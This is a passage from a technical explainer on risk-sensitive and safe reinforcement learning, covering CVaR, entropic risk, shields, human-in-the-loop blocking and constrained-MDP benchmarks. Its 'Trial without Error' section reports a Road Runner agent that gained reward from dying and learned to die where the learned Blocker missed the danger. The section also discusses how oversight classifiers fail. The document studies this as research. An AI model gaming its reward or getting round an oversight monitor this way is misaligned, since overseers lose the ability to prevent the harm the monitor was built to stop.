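The average of this function is zero exactly when the estimate equals the entropic risk. But the exponential can make a single update extremely large. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.01, the learning rate is 0.1, and the estimate for aisle A is 10. One collision lowers the estimate to about −243,000, far below the worst possible return, and each trip without a collision then raises it by at most 10. Designers would need a much smaller learning rate or a limit on the estimates. The convergence proof by Su and colleagues assumes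 that the temporal-difference errors stay within fixed bounds.

Discounting causes another problem. *Multiplicative Rewards in Markovian Models* explained why an agent with exponential utility can ignore its past rewards when there is no discounting. *RASR* (2022) shows that, with discounting, the coefficient shrinks at every step, to $\beta\gamma^t$ at step $t$. If $\beta$ starts at 0.01 and $\gamma$ is 0.99, the coefficient falls below 0.00123 at step 209. A vehicle that reaches the junction before step 209 takes aisle B, and one that arrives at step 209 or later takes aisle A, although the risk is the same.

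Su and colleagues avoid this by considering tasks that eventually end and not discounting rewards. The best policy then depends only on the current state, and their Q-learning algorithm converges to it with probability 1 when the values are stored in a table.

They also give an algorithm for *entropic value at risk* (EVaR), which replaces the coefficient with a probability level $c$:

$$\mathrm{EVaR}_c[G] = \sup_{\beta > 0}\left\{\mathrm{ERM}_\beta[G] + \frac{\log c}{\beta}\right\}$$

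An operator may find "the worst 1%" easier to choose than a coefficient of 0.008. But EVaR at the 1% level can be much lower than the average of the worst 1% of outcomes, which is CVaR. For aisle A, EVaR is about −746 and CVaR is −91.

### A limit on the probability of an accident

Geibel and Wysotzki question whether the return should include a penalty for accidents at all. Their example is a chemical plant, where the return is the plant's yield and an explosion could kill people. In their method, the operator sets a limit $\omega$ on the probability that a run ends in an *error state*, and the agent maximises its return within that limit.

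The agent learns two tables. $Q$ holds the expected return as usual. $\bar{Q}$ holds the probability of ending in an error state, which the agent learns by the same kind of update, with a signal of 1 for an error and 0 for everything else. It then takes the action with the highest combined score:

$$Q_\xi(s,a) = \xi\,Q(s,a) - \bar{Q}(s,a)$$

The weight $\xi$ starts at zero, so at first the agent only minimises the probability of an accident. If even this policy exceeds the risk limit $\omega$, the limit is impossible to meet. Otherwise the method raises $\xi$ in small steps, retraining the agent each time, until the risk in some state exceeds $\omega$.

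Without the −1,000 penalty, a collision in the two-aisle example earns nothing. Aisle A then has an expected return of 9.99 and a risk of 0.001, while aisle B has a return of 8 and no risk. The agent switches to aisle A when $\xi$ exceeds about 0.0005. Aisle A is acceptable if the operator's limit is one collision in 500 trips, but with a limit of one in 10,000 the agent has to stay in aisle B.

Geibel and Wysotzki show that when the two tables use the same discount factor, the method is equivalent to ordinary Q-learning with an extra penalty of $1/\xi$ for entering an error state. At the switching point, $1/\xi$ is 1,990, the break-even penalty for this collision rate. The operator therefore specifies an accident rate, and the algorithm searches for the corresponding penalty in points.

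The method considers only policies that always take the same action in the same state. With a limit of one collision in 2,000 trips, the best policy would send half the trips through aisle A, for an average of about 9 points. The method would send every trip through aisle B, for 8 points. Like any risk estimate learned from experience, its second table also needs accidents to learn from.

Ranking policies by accident probability can give a very different order from ranking them by variance. Geibel and Wysotzki found in their tests that a policy heading for the error states as fast as possible had no higher variance than one heading for the goal. The warehouse door above the two-metre drop is an extreme case, because its reward is always −1,000 and so has zero variance.

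### Learning the whole distribution

The methods above build the attitude to risk into what the agent learns. A *distributional DQN* instead learns an approximation of the whole distribution of returns for each action, from which it can calculate several measures. The best-known versions are:

- *C51* (2017), which spaces 51 possible returns evenly over a fixed range and learns a probability for each.
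- *QR-DQN* (2018), which fixes the probabilities and learns the returns, in the form of quantiles. The 10% quantile, for example, is the return that about 10% of outcomes fall below.
- *IQN* (2018), which takes the probability level as an extra input to the network and can therefore output any quantile.

All of them normally take the action with the highest mean, so they remain risk-neutral. To make the agent cautious, designers can have it rank actions by CVaR:

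| Fraction of worst outcomes | CVaR of aisle A | CVaR of aisle B | Aisle the agent prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (the mean) | 8.99 | 8 | A |
| 60% | 8.32 | 8 | A |
| 50% | 7.98 | 8 | B |
| 10% | −0.1 | 8 | B |
| 1% | −91 | 8 | B |

The value is −91 because collisions make up a tenth of the worst 1% of outcomes, and $0.1 \times (-1{,}000) + 0.9 \times 10 = -91$. CVaR still permits some collisions, since at the 1% level the agent would return to aisle A if the collision rate fell below 1 in 50,500.

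These figures are correct only if the network represents the tail accurately, which the usual settings don't ensure. C51's standard range for Atari games is −10 to 10. Any return below −10 counts as −10, so the CVaR of aisle A over the worst 1% would be 8, the same as aisle B's. QR-DQN commonly learns 200 quantiles, the lowest at the 0.25% level. A collision with a probability of 0.1% lies below that level, so with exact quantile learning all 200 quantiles would equal 10, and any risk measure computed from them would show no risk. QR-DQN would need more than 500 evenly spaced quantiles for at least one to reflect the collision.

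IQN can reach further into the tail, but it estimates CVaR from random samples. If it draws 32 probability levels from the worst 1%, there is a 3.4% chance that none falls in the part containing the collision. The agent would then take aisle A on that trip, even with a perfect network.

Hau, Delage and colleagues (2024) point out in *Q-learning for Quantile MDPs* that when IQN ranks actions by CVaR, it is also unclear by what criterion the finished policy is optimal over a whole task. They credit this objection to Lim and Malik. The problem arises because CVaR can rank the same two actions differently depending on the point in the task from which the agent starts counting rewards.

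### A plan that the agent later abandons

Suppose the vehicle usually has a clear route from the dock, worth a guaranteed 20 points. On 1 trip in 100 that route is closed, and the vehicle must go to the junction and choose between aisles A and B. There are no driving costs or discounting, and the operator wants the best CVaR over the worst 1% of trips.

From the dock, the worst 1% of trips are the ones that go to the junction. They average 8.99 if the vehicle plans to take aisle A and 8 if it plans to take aisle B, so the best plan is aisle A. Then the clear route closes, and the vehicle reaches the junction and applies the same rule again. The worst 1% of outcomes from there average −91 in aisle A and 8 in aisle B, so the vehicle abandons its plan and takes aisle B.

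This is called *time inconsistency*. Both calculations are correct. From the dock, aisle A causes a collision on 1 trip in 100,000, but from the junction it causes one on 1 trip in 1,000. An expected return can't produce this reversal, because the average return from the dock is a weighted average of the returns from the junction and on the clear route. If aisle A improves the average at the junction, it also improves the average at the dock.

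In an ordinary Bellman equation, the best action at the junction doesn't depend on what happened before. If the agent stores the junction's best CVaR, 8, and passes it back to the dock, it never finds the plan worth 8.99. To find that plan, the agent must take into account at the junction which tail of outcomes the operator is judging.

A reformulation of CVaR shows what information is missing. For the worst fraction $c$:

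$$\mathrm{CVaR}_c(G) = \max_{y}\left\{\, y - \frac{1}{c}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max(y - G,\, 0)\right]\right\}$$

The best threshold $y$ is a quantile of the return, and the expectation is the average shortfall below it. Once $y$ is fixed, the agent only has to minimise this average, which is a risk-neutral problem. The shortfall depends on the whole return, so the state must include the amount still needed to reach the threshold. After a reward $r$, that amount changes from $y$ to $(y - r)/\gamma$.

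When the vehicle plans from the dock, the best threshold is 10, and the vehicle reaches the junction still needing 10 points. Aisle A has an average shortfall of $0.001 \times 1{,}010 = 1.01$, and aisle B always falls short by 2, so the vehicle takes aisle A as planned. When the vehicle starts at the junction, the best threshold is 8. Aisle A's average shortfall is then 1.008 and aisle B's is zero, so the vehicle takes aisle B. Because the state includes the amount still needed, the table has separate entries for these two cases.

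The larger state must be chosen correctly. Hau and colleagues report that a published Q-learning method for CVaR relied on planning equations that later turned out to be wrong.

### Applying caution at every step

Designers can avoid time inconsistency by applying the risk measure to each step instead of to the whole return:

$$Q(s,a) = \mathrm{CVaR}_c\left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

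Delage calls measures of this kind *dynamic*, and measures of the whole return *static*. A dynamic measure fits a Bellman equation, and an agent that uses one never abandons its plans, but the measure's values are hard to interpret. The rule that weights bad surprises is also dynamic.

Suppose a forklift blocks a route on 1% of trips, and the vehicle hits it on 1% of those trips. A collision then has a probability of 1 in 10,000. Its reward is −1,000, and the reward for every other trip is 10. The static CVaR over the worst 1% of trips is −0.1, but the dynamic CVaR is −1,000 because it takes the worst 1% of the worst 1%. If a detour had a guaranteed reward of −5, the original route would score higher than the detour under the static measure but lower under the dynamic one. An operator who asks for protection against the worst 1% may therefore get an agent that plans for events 100 times rarer,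 and the effect compounds with more steps.

Wu, Lei and Huang (2026), in *Adaptive Finite-Budget Training for CVaR Risk-Aware Q-Learning*, examine how to learn a dynamic CVaR from limited data. Their starting point is a method with two nested loops. The inner loop estimates the threshold $y$ for each action, and the outer loop updates the Q-values. The method converges with unlimited data but can be unstable with less, because errors in the threshold grow on their way into the Q-value. For an outcome $x$ in the tail, the target is:

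$$\frac{x}{c} - \left(\frac{1}{c} - 1\right)y$$

With $c$ at 20%, this is $5x - 4y$, so an error of 1 point in the threshold moves the target by 4 points. With $c$ at 1%, the same error moves it by 99 points.

Wu and colleagues kept the objective and changed only the training schedule. For example, they shrank the inner steps separately for each state-action pair, and for the first 60% of training the agent took whichever action it had tried least. With the same 856,000 samples, the average remaining error in the Bellman equation for the Q-values fell from 1.22 to 0.19. They trained on daily Bitcoin prices, so trying every action did no harm. In a warehouse, the same schedule would send the vehicle through dangerous aisles as often as safe ones.

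### Quantile Q-learning

Hau and colleagues developed a Q-learning algorithm for a static quantile of the return, or *value at risk* (VaR). The agent keeps separate Q-values for a grid of probability levels. Each update adjusts a level's estimate using a loss that weights errors above and below the estimate unequally, averaged over all the levels at the next state. The convergence proof requires the same step-size conditions as ordinary Q-learning, but it covers only Q-values stored in a table and tasks with a fixed number of steps.

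After each reward, the agent calculates how much more it needs to reach its quantile, then moves to the lowest level at the next state that can deliver that amount. After a bad start it needs more, which pushes it towards a less cautious level. A vehicle that needs 10 points from its last trip will take aisle A, because aisle B gives only 8.

Even without a bad start, a quantile can fail to reflect a rare accident. Because 99.9% of trips are uneventful, the 1% quantile of aisle A is 10, and the agent takes aisle A. It avoids aisle A only if the operator sets the level below 0.1%, and then it treats the collision as certain. The algorithm provably finds the best policy for its objective, but a quantile is often the wrong objective for rare accidents.

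*Planning and Learning in Average Risk-aware MDPs* (2025) notes that for agents judged by their long-run average, risk-aware Q-learning seemed to exist only for the entropic risk measure, whereas discounted and fixed-length tasks had methods for CVaR, quantiles and coherent risk measures in general.

*Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation* (2026) analyses a risk-averse Q-learning method that estimates values as weighted sums of features instead of storing them in a table. It uses *mini-batch* risk measures, which apply a measure to a few sampled outcomes at a time and average the results. For instance, if the measure takes the worse of two sampled trips, aisle A is worth about 7.98 and the agent takes aisle B. The method requires the Q-values to be linear in the features, which a DQN's are not.

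### What caution costs in experiments

An agent that takes aisle B gives up 11% of its expected return. This loss has varied widely in experiments. In the ledge experiment by Clements and colleagues, taking the safe path reduced return by about 17%.

Geibel and Wysotzki's grid had 36 cells, including 11 error states along two edges and two goals worth 1 point each. One goal was next to the error states. The agent moved in an unintended direction 21% of the time, and the operator's limit on the probability of an error was 13%. The policy with the highest return averaged 0.46, but its probability of an error exceeded the limit when the agent started from either of two ordinary cells. The policy with the lowest risk stayed within the limit everywhere and averaged 0.442, about 4% less. The combined method produced a policy between these two that also stayed within the limit.

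In the Bitcoin test, the CVaR agent earned 23.6% on prices from after the training period, while holding Bitcoin earned 35.4%. The agent's volatility was 9.6%, compared with 47.9% for holding Bitcoin. Someone who kept a fifth of their money in Bitcoin and the rest in cash would have had about the same volatility as the agent but a return of only about 7%, so a smaller stake doesn't explain the agent's result. Wu and colleagues compared the agent with a fixed investment and with the older training schedule, not with a DQN, so the test doesn't show how much a risk-neutral agent would have earned.

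Hau and colleagues compared risk-neutral and risk-averse policies directly, on seven small tasks. They ran each finished policy 10,000 times and recorded the 25% quantile of its return. The quantile policies in this comparison came from a planning version of the method, which knows the environment's probabilities. Results for five of the tasks were:

| Task | Risk-neutral | Static quantile | Quantile at every step | Distributional rule |
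|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff walking | −9.72 | −9.11 | −86.10 | −9.20 |
| Machine replacement | −2.95 | −2.84 | −20.00 | −18.21 |
| Gambler's ruin | 3.14 | 4.78 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| River swimming | 32.8 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Inventory | 957.45 | 968.31 | 953.00 | 953.00 |

The "distributional rule" chooses actions as risk-sensitive distributional DQNs do. In three of the five tasks, it did worse than the risk-neutral policy on the measure it was supposed to improve, which supports the objection to IQN.

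Applying the quantile at every step did worst on the cliff. A likely reason is that a 25% quantile ignores any event with a probability below 25% at that step. If each of ten steps had a 10% chance of a slip, the update would ignore the risk at every step, yet the agent would slip at least once on 65% of crossings.

The static quantile method had the best or joint-best score on every task, but the comparison favours it because it optimises that score. The 25% quantile also does not measure how bad the worst quarter of runs were, so a policy that fell off the cliff in one run out of five could score as well as one that never fell.

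## Can an agent learn to avoid catastrophes without causing them?

An agent can learn to avoid a catastrophe it has never caused, but only if it learns about the danger from a person, a formal model of the environment, or records of accidents that happened to others. Methods that derive a safety limit from the agent's own experience can make the final policy safer, but they usually don't prevent accidents during training.

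### A person who blocks dangerous actions

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) placed a person between the agent and its environment. At each step the person saw the situation and the action the agent had chosen. If the action would cause a catastrophe, the person replaced it with a safe one and gave the agent a penalty. The agent could therefore learn from the penalty without the action taking effect.

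Nobody can watch an agent for 100 million steps, so the researchers recorded the person's decisions and trained a classifier, the "Blocker", to imitate them. They set it to block doubtful actions too, accepting some false alarms. After about four and a half hours, the Blocker replaced the person for the rest of training.

They tested the method on three Atari games and chose an event in each to count as a catastrophe:

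| Game | Catastrophe | Catastrophes with blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle moves close to the bottom of the screen | None |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | None |
| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on level 1 | 0.0001 per frame |

Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. In Road Runner, they died at a rate of 0.005 per frame. Blocking reduced that rate by a factor of 50 but didn't eliminate deaths.

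Road Runner was harder because the agent could gain from dying. If it died at the right moment, it repeated part of level 1, where it scored more points than on level 2. An early version of the Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to wait in the top right corner of the screen for its pursuer, the Coyote, to kill it. The Blocker didn't detect the danger there, and the death rate rose almost to the level without oversight. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 training labels, which reduced the rate from 0.002 to 0.0001. When an agent gains reward from accidents, training reinforces the ones that the classifier misses, so a low average error rate is weak protection.

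Saunders and colleagues also tried penalties without blocking. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than anything the agent could earn in a game, but the agent never stopped causing catastrophes. To find out why, they measured how often a trained Pong agent attempted one:

| Network | Chooses actions at random from its policy | Always takes its preferred action |
|---|---|---|
| Still learning | 0.012 per game | 0.079 per game |
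| Frozen | 0.003 per game | 0 |

Freezing the network helped in both cases, which suggests that continued training was the main cause. This supports Lipton and colleagues' explanation that deep agents forget dangers they have learned to avoid. It also means that the Blocker must stay in place even after the agent masters the game. But the same Blocker can protect other agents. In Pong, it prevented all catastrophes by several other agents, including a Double DQN and an agent that the researchers had previously rewarded for causing catastrophes.

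The main obstacle is the cost of labelling. Saunders and colleagues estimate the person's time as:

$$C = t \times \rho \times N$$

Here $t$ is the time needed to label one observation, $N$ is the number of catastrophic examples the classifier needs, and $\rho$ (rho) is the number of observations per catastrophic example. In Pong these were 0.8 seconds, 120 and 166, which gives about 4.4 hours of labelling. But once the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, $\rho$ rose to about 100,000. If the person had started with an agent that careful, the labelling would have taken 110 days. Suppose 1 in 1,000 trips through aisle A of the warehouse comes close to a collision, and each trip lasts a minute. Collecting 120 examples would take 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work.

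The person must also be able to act in time. In all three games, the agent could avoid the catastrophes by changing course at the last moment. On the warehouse ramp, where the vehicle can't stop or turn, the person would have to block the action at the junction, several steps before the drop.

The method has no formal guarantee. Safety depends on the person's attention during the first phase and on the classifier's accuracy afterwards. According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), systems for training physical robots with human help still generally rely on an operator to monitor the robot, decide when to intervene and make the correction. The paper's system gives those jobs to a second learning agent but keeps the operator as a backup for safety.

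### Deciding when to ask

An agent would need less supervision if it could recognise when it needed help. Plaut and colleagues studied this problem mathematically in their 2024 paper. At each step $t$, the agent sees a situation $x_t$ and either takes an action $y_t$ or asks a mentor, who demonstrates the right action. Let $\mu_t(x_t, y_t)$ be the probability that the action avoids a catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. The product of these probabilities is the chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether. The agent's *regret* is the difference between the mentor's chance and its own:

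$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, \pi^m(x_t)) - \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, y_t)$$

Here $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy and $T$ is the number of steps. The agent never observes these probabilities and learns only from the mentor's answers, so it can learn without having an accident.

The aim is for both the expected regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks to approach zero as $T$ grows. This is impossible in general, but possible if the agent knows a class of policies that contains the mentor's and is simple enough to learn. The proof also assumes *local generalization*, which means that advice for one situation is nearly as good in a similar one:

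$$\left|\mu_t(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x, \pi^m(x'))\right| \le L\,\lVert x - x' \rVert$$

The right-hand side is the distance between the two situations multiplied by a constant $L$. The algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy and lowers it when the policy disagrees with the mentor. It uses these weights to select a policy, which recommends an action. The agent takes that action only if the mentor has already chosen it in a nearby situation, and otherwise asks the mentor. The weights keep the number of mistakes low, and the distance rule limits how dangerous each mistake can be.

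The guarantee may take a very long time to become useful. If $n$ numbers describe each situation, then, leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound on the share of steps spent asking shrinks as:

$$T^{-1/(4n+2)}$$

With one number, the share is 10% after a million steps. With ten numbers it is still 72%, and reaching 10% would take $10^{42}$ steps. The 2025 follow-up by Plaut and colleagues improves the exponent to $-1/(2n+2)$, which lowers that figure to $10^{22}$ steps. These are worst-case bounds, so a real agent might ask much less often, but they don't guarantee that supervision can end early.

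The guarantee also depends on how safe the mentor is. If the mentor has a collision on 1 trip in 1,000, its chance of completing 1,000 trips safely is 37%, and the theorem guarantees the agent only about the same chance. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid applications for which no reliably safe mentor exists.

Local generalization can fail if the agent's description of a situation omits what makes it dangerous. Suppose the warehouse door above the two-metre drop looks exactly like a delivery door to the agent. The agent then measures zero distance between the two situations, so it treats the dangerous door as familiar and doesn't ask for help.

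### A formal model that rules actions out

If designers can write down what must never happen and how the environment can behave, a program can work out in advance which actions are dangerous. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) call the result a *shield* in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*. In one version, the shield removes unsafe actions before the agent chooses. In another, the agent chooses first, and the shield replaces any unsafe choice with a safe one.

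The main example is a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow or run dry. When the valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second, and between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second whether the valve is open or closed. To limit wear, the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds at a time. The agent must learn to run the tank's heater with little energy, and nobody knows in advance how energy use depends on the water level.

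To build the shield, the program treats the environment as an opponent that can do anything the model permits. It finds every state from which the controller can stay safe forever, whatever the opponent does. The shield then allows an action only if every possible result is one of those states. For example, if the valve opens at 94 litres, three seconds of inflow could bring the tank to 100 litres, so the shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres. Three seconds with the valve closed could drain 3 litres, so the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres.

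As long as the real environment behaves only in ways the model allows, the agent can't violate the specification during or after training. This holds for any learning algorithm, including a DQN that explores at random or forgets what it has learned. Q-learning also keeps its convergence guarantee, because an environment with some actions removed is still a Markov decision process. The agent may need to observe the shield's internal state as well as the environment's.

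In one test, a DQN learned to drive a simulated car around a block. Without a shield, the car was still crashing at the end of training, but with a shield it never crashed and learned faster. In Seaquest, the submarine game in which Lipton and colleagues' fear penalty failed to reduce deaths, a shield enforced two rules about when to surface. The DQN never broke either rule, and its score was about the same as without the shield. But the submarine could still lose lives by colliding with fish, which the shield didn't cover. The shield also read the oxygen level and depth directly from the simulator, while the DQN had to learn from the screen.

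The protection can disappear if the model is wrong. Suppose water enters the tank faster than the model's maximum rate. Alshiekh and colleagues count any such event as a win for the controller, because the shield only has to work in environments that match the model. The shield they construct then allows every action, so an operator would need a separate alarm or a safe fallback for this case.

A basic shield also depends only on which outcomes are possible, not how likely they are, so it has the same drawback as Heger's worst-case rule. If collisions were possible in both aisles, however rare, it would leave the vehicle waiting at the junction. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a tool that can account for probabilities. In a grid with slippery ground, it calculates the lowest achievable probability of ever falling into lava, and designers can set different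 thresholds for the shield. The tool can generate the formal model automatically, before training, because the environment is a program with known rules. For a real warehouse, somebody would have to work out those rules.

Shields are closely related to *safety filters*, which also stop unsafe actions from reaching the environment. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that if the filter is permissive enough, the agent eventually performs as well as one trained directly under hard safety limits. In the paper's tests on Safety Gymnasium, a widely used set of simulated robot tasks, approximate filters greatly reduced or eliminated safety violations during training and matched or outperformed methods that learn to satisfy a constraint.

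### Records of past accidents

In some fields the accidents have already happened, and an agent can learn from the records. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) uses the intensive-care records of 19,611 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, of whom 1,881 died. Finding the best treatment would require trying alternatives on patients, so the method identifies treatments to avoid.

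A *dead end* is a state from which a bad outcome is certain, whatever anyone does next. The method trains two Double DQNs without discounting. One gets a reward of −1 if the patient dies and 0 otherwise, and the other gets 1 if the patient recovers and 0 otherwise. The first network's correct Q-value, $Q_D^*$, is minus the probability of death after a treatment, assuming the best possible care from then on, so in a dead end it is −1 for every treatment. Ordinary risk-neutral Q-learning suits this task because the expected return gives a probability.

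Fatemi and colleagues prove that a policy $\pi$ limits dangerous treatments in proportion to their risk if it satisfies:

$$\pi(s,a) \le 1 + Q_D^*(s,a)$$

A treatment that has an 80% chance of leading to a dead end may therefore be used at most 20% of the time. This is a weak limit for rare accidents. If a collision in aisle A counts as the bad outcome, the rule still lets the vehicle use aisle A on 99.9% of trips. The rule can also permit large risks. An action with a 50% chance of leading to a dead end may be used half the time, so that action alone can create a 25% chance of leading to a dead end at each decision.

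In the test data, 32.6% of the 282 patients who died had a "red flag" for more than eight hours, compared with 0.5% of the 2,660 who survived, or about 92 and 13 people. About one in eight of the patients flagged for that long therefore survived, so a long-lasting flag does not prove that a patient has reached a dead end.

The method flags a state using the median value across the 25 possible treatments, because the highest value is especially likely to be an error when few patients received that treatment. But even when the median is low, one of the treatments might still save the patient. Fatemi and colleagues warn against using the flags to withhold care. They didn't test the method on another hospital's records or ask clinicians to assess its advice. Doctors may also give stronger treatments to patients who are already sicker, so a treatment associated with death hasn't necessarily caused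 it.

*Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi, 2023) changes the original method in two ways. Its networks learn the whole distribution of returns and raise warnings according to CVaR. It also uses conservative Q-learning, which lowers the estimates for treatments poorly represented in the data. On records of 6,188 sepsis patients, the new method raised warnings 10 hours earlier on average than the original. Its warnings were similarly early for patients who survived, so some of the extra time came from raising warnings more readily.

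A better test is how well the flags separate patients who died from survivors, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect:

| What the networks learn | Without the conservative penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Expected return | 0.663 | 0.769 |
| Distribution of returns, flagged by CVaR | 0.774 | 0.791 |

Either change alone produced more than 80% of the total gain. The improvement from the second row probably has little to do with risk aversion. The return in the first decision process is always −1 or 0, so if the probability of death is $p$, the CVaR over the worst fraction $c$ of outcomes is:

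$$\mathrm{CVaR}_c = -\min\left(1,\; \frac{p}{c}\right)$$

With $c$ at 10%, a patient with a 5% chance of dying scores −0.5. The score falls as $p$ rises, until it reaches −1, so it never reverses the original method's ranking of two patients. With perfect estimates, designers could get the same flags by changing the threshold on $p$. The gain more likely came from better estimates by the networks trained on distributions.

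Both methods need records of dangerous actions and their outcomes. Hospitals have such records because many patients have died, but a new kind of warehouse may have none.

A learned predictive model might help fill such gaps. Saunders and colleagues suggest that an agent could learn how the world works by exploring safely, then predict which untried actions are catastrophic. They compare this to chemists, who know to avoid certain chemicals even if nobody has ever been exposed to them. They didn't test the idea, and the model would have to be accurate exactly where the agent had no data. In ASRS-Lab, the agents trained on an expert's recordings still failed, though less often.

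### Limits on average cost

Much of the research on safe reinforcement learning gives the agent a second signal, a *cost*, for unsafe events. The usual formulation is the *constrained Markov decision process*, in which the agent must solve:

$$\max_{\pi} V^{\pi}(s) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C^{\pi}(s) \le d$$

Here $V^{\pi}$ is the expected return, $C^{\pi}$ is the expected discounted sum of costs, and $d$ is the limit on $C^{\pi}$. Because the limit applies to an average, the agent is risk-neutral about harm as well as reward.

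*SB-TRPO* (2025) lists what counts as a cost in several Safety Gymnasium tasks, including touching a hazard, leaving a safe region and exceeding a speed limit. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used a cost limit of 25 for episodes of 1,000 steps. If each unsafe step costs 1, a robot can be unsafe on 2.5% of its steps and still comply. It would also comply on average if it had 39 perfect episodes and then one in which every step was unsafe. Two of the methods tested, PCPO and IPO, earned higher returns but never found a policy that met even this limit.

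The limit also applies to the agent's final policy, and many methods enforce it only after the agent violates it. A common approach subtracts $\lambda$ times the cost from the reward and raises $\lambda$ when measured costs exceed the limit. Suppose the warehouse operator allows one collision in 10,000 trips, and a collision has a cost of 1 and earns no reward. The agent then prefers aisle B only when $\lambda$ is above 1,990. Suppose also that $\lambda$ starts at 0, and after every 1,000 trips the method raises it by 100 for each collision above the permitted average of 0.1.

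Aisle A has about one collision per 1,000 trips, so $\lambda$ rises by about 90 after every 1,000 trips. The agent has about 22 collisions before it switches to aisle B. Aisle B has no collisions, so $\lambda$ falls by 10 after every 1,000 trips, and the agent soon returns to aisle A. In the long run, it makes about a tenth of its trips through aisle A, and its average collision rate matches the limit. Starting with a higher $\lambda$ would prevent most of the early collisions, but the designers would need to know the risk in advance to choose it.

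Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, compared seven methods for handling costs with ordinary PPO, which ignores them. The benchmark has eight simulated robot tasks, each at three levels of difficulty. The researchers trained each agent for 500 million steps and called the final policy safe if its average cost per episode was below 25:

| Method | How it handles costs | Safe at level 1 | Safe at level 3 | Highest reward among safe policies, out of 24 |
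|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ignores them | 25% | 0% | 2 |
| PPOCost | Subtracts them from the reward | 88% | 25% | 1 |
| PPOLag | Adjusts $\lambda$ during training | 88% | 100% | 2 |
| PPOPID | Adjusts $\lambda$ more responsively | 100% | 88% | 1 |
| PPOSauté | Adds the remaining budget to the state | 38% | 12% | 1 |
| P3O | Increases the penalty after violations | 62% | 75% | 8 |
| FOCOPS | Restricts each change to the policy | 75% | 88% | 6 |
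| CRPO | Alternates between improving reward and reducing cost | 75% | 38% | 3 |

Subtracting costs from the reward worked in most of the easy tasks but in only a quarter of the hardest ones, so a penalty that is adequate in one environment may be too small in another. PPOLag was safe most often but didn't reach high rewards. P3O most often had the highest reward among safe policies, but it exceeded the cost limit in more than a quarter of the tests.

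These results describe finished policies, so they leave out any violations during training. Even an agent that always stayed within the limit while training could do a lot of harm. With 1,000-step episodes, an agent that stayed exactly at the limit for 500 million steps would accumulate a cost of 12.5 million. That cost is harmless in a simulator, but no operator could accept it from a real robot.

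The benchmark measures safety only by average cost, as does Safety Gymnasium, which *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as designed around average-cost budgets. The benchmark also doesn't cover methods that learn a predictive model. In most of the tests, the agents received precise readings of their own position and of nearby objects. When Tomilin and colleagues gave four of the methods, including PPO, camera images instead, none learned a useful policy on five of the eight tasks. On the other three, the agents earned less reward and had more difficulty staying within the cost limit.
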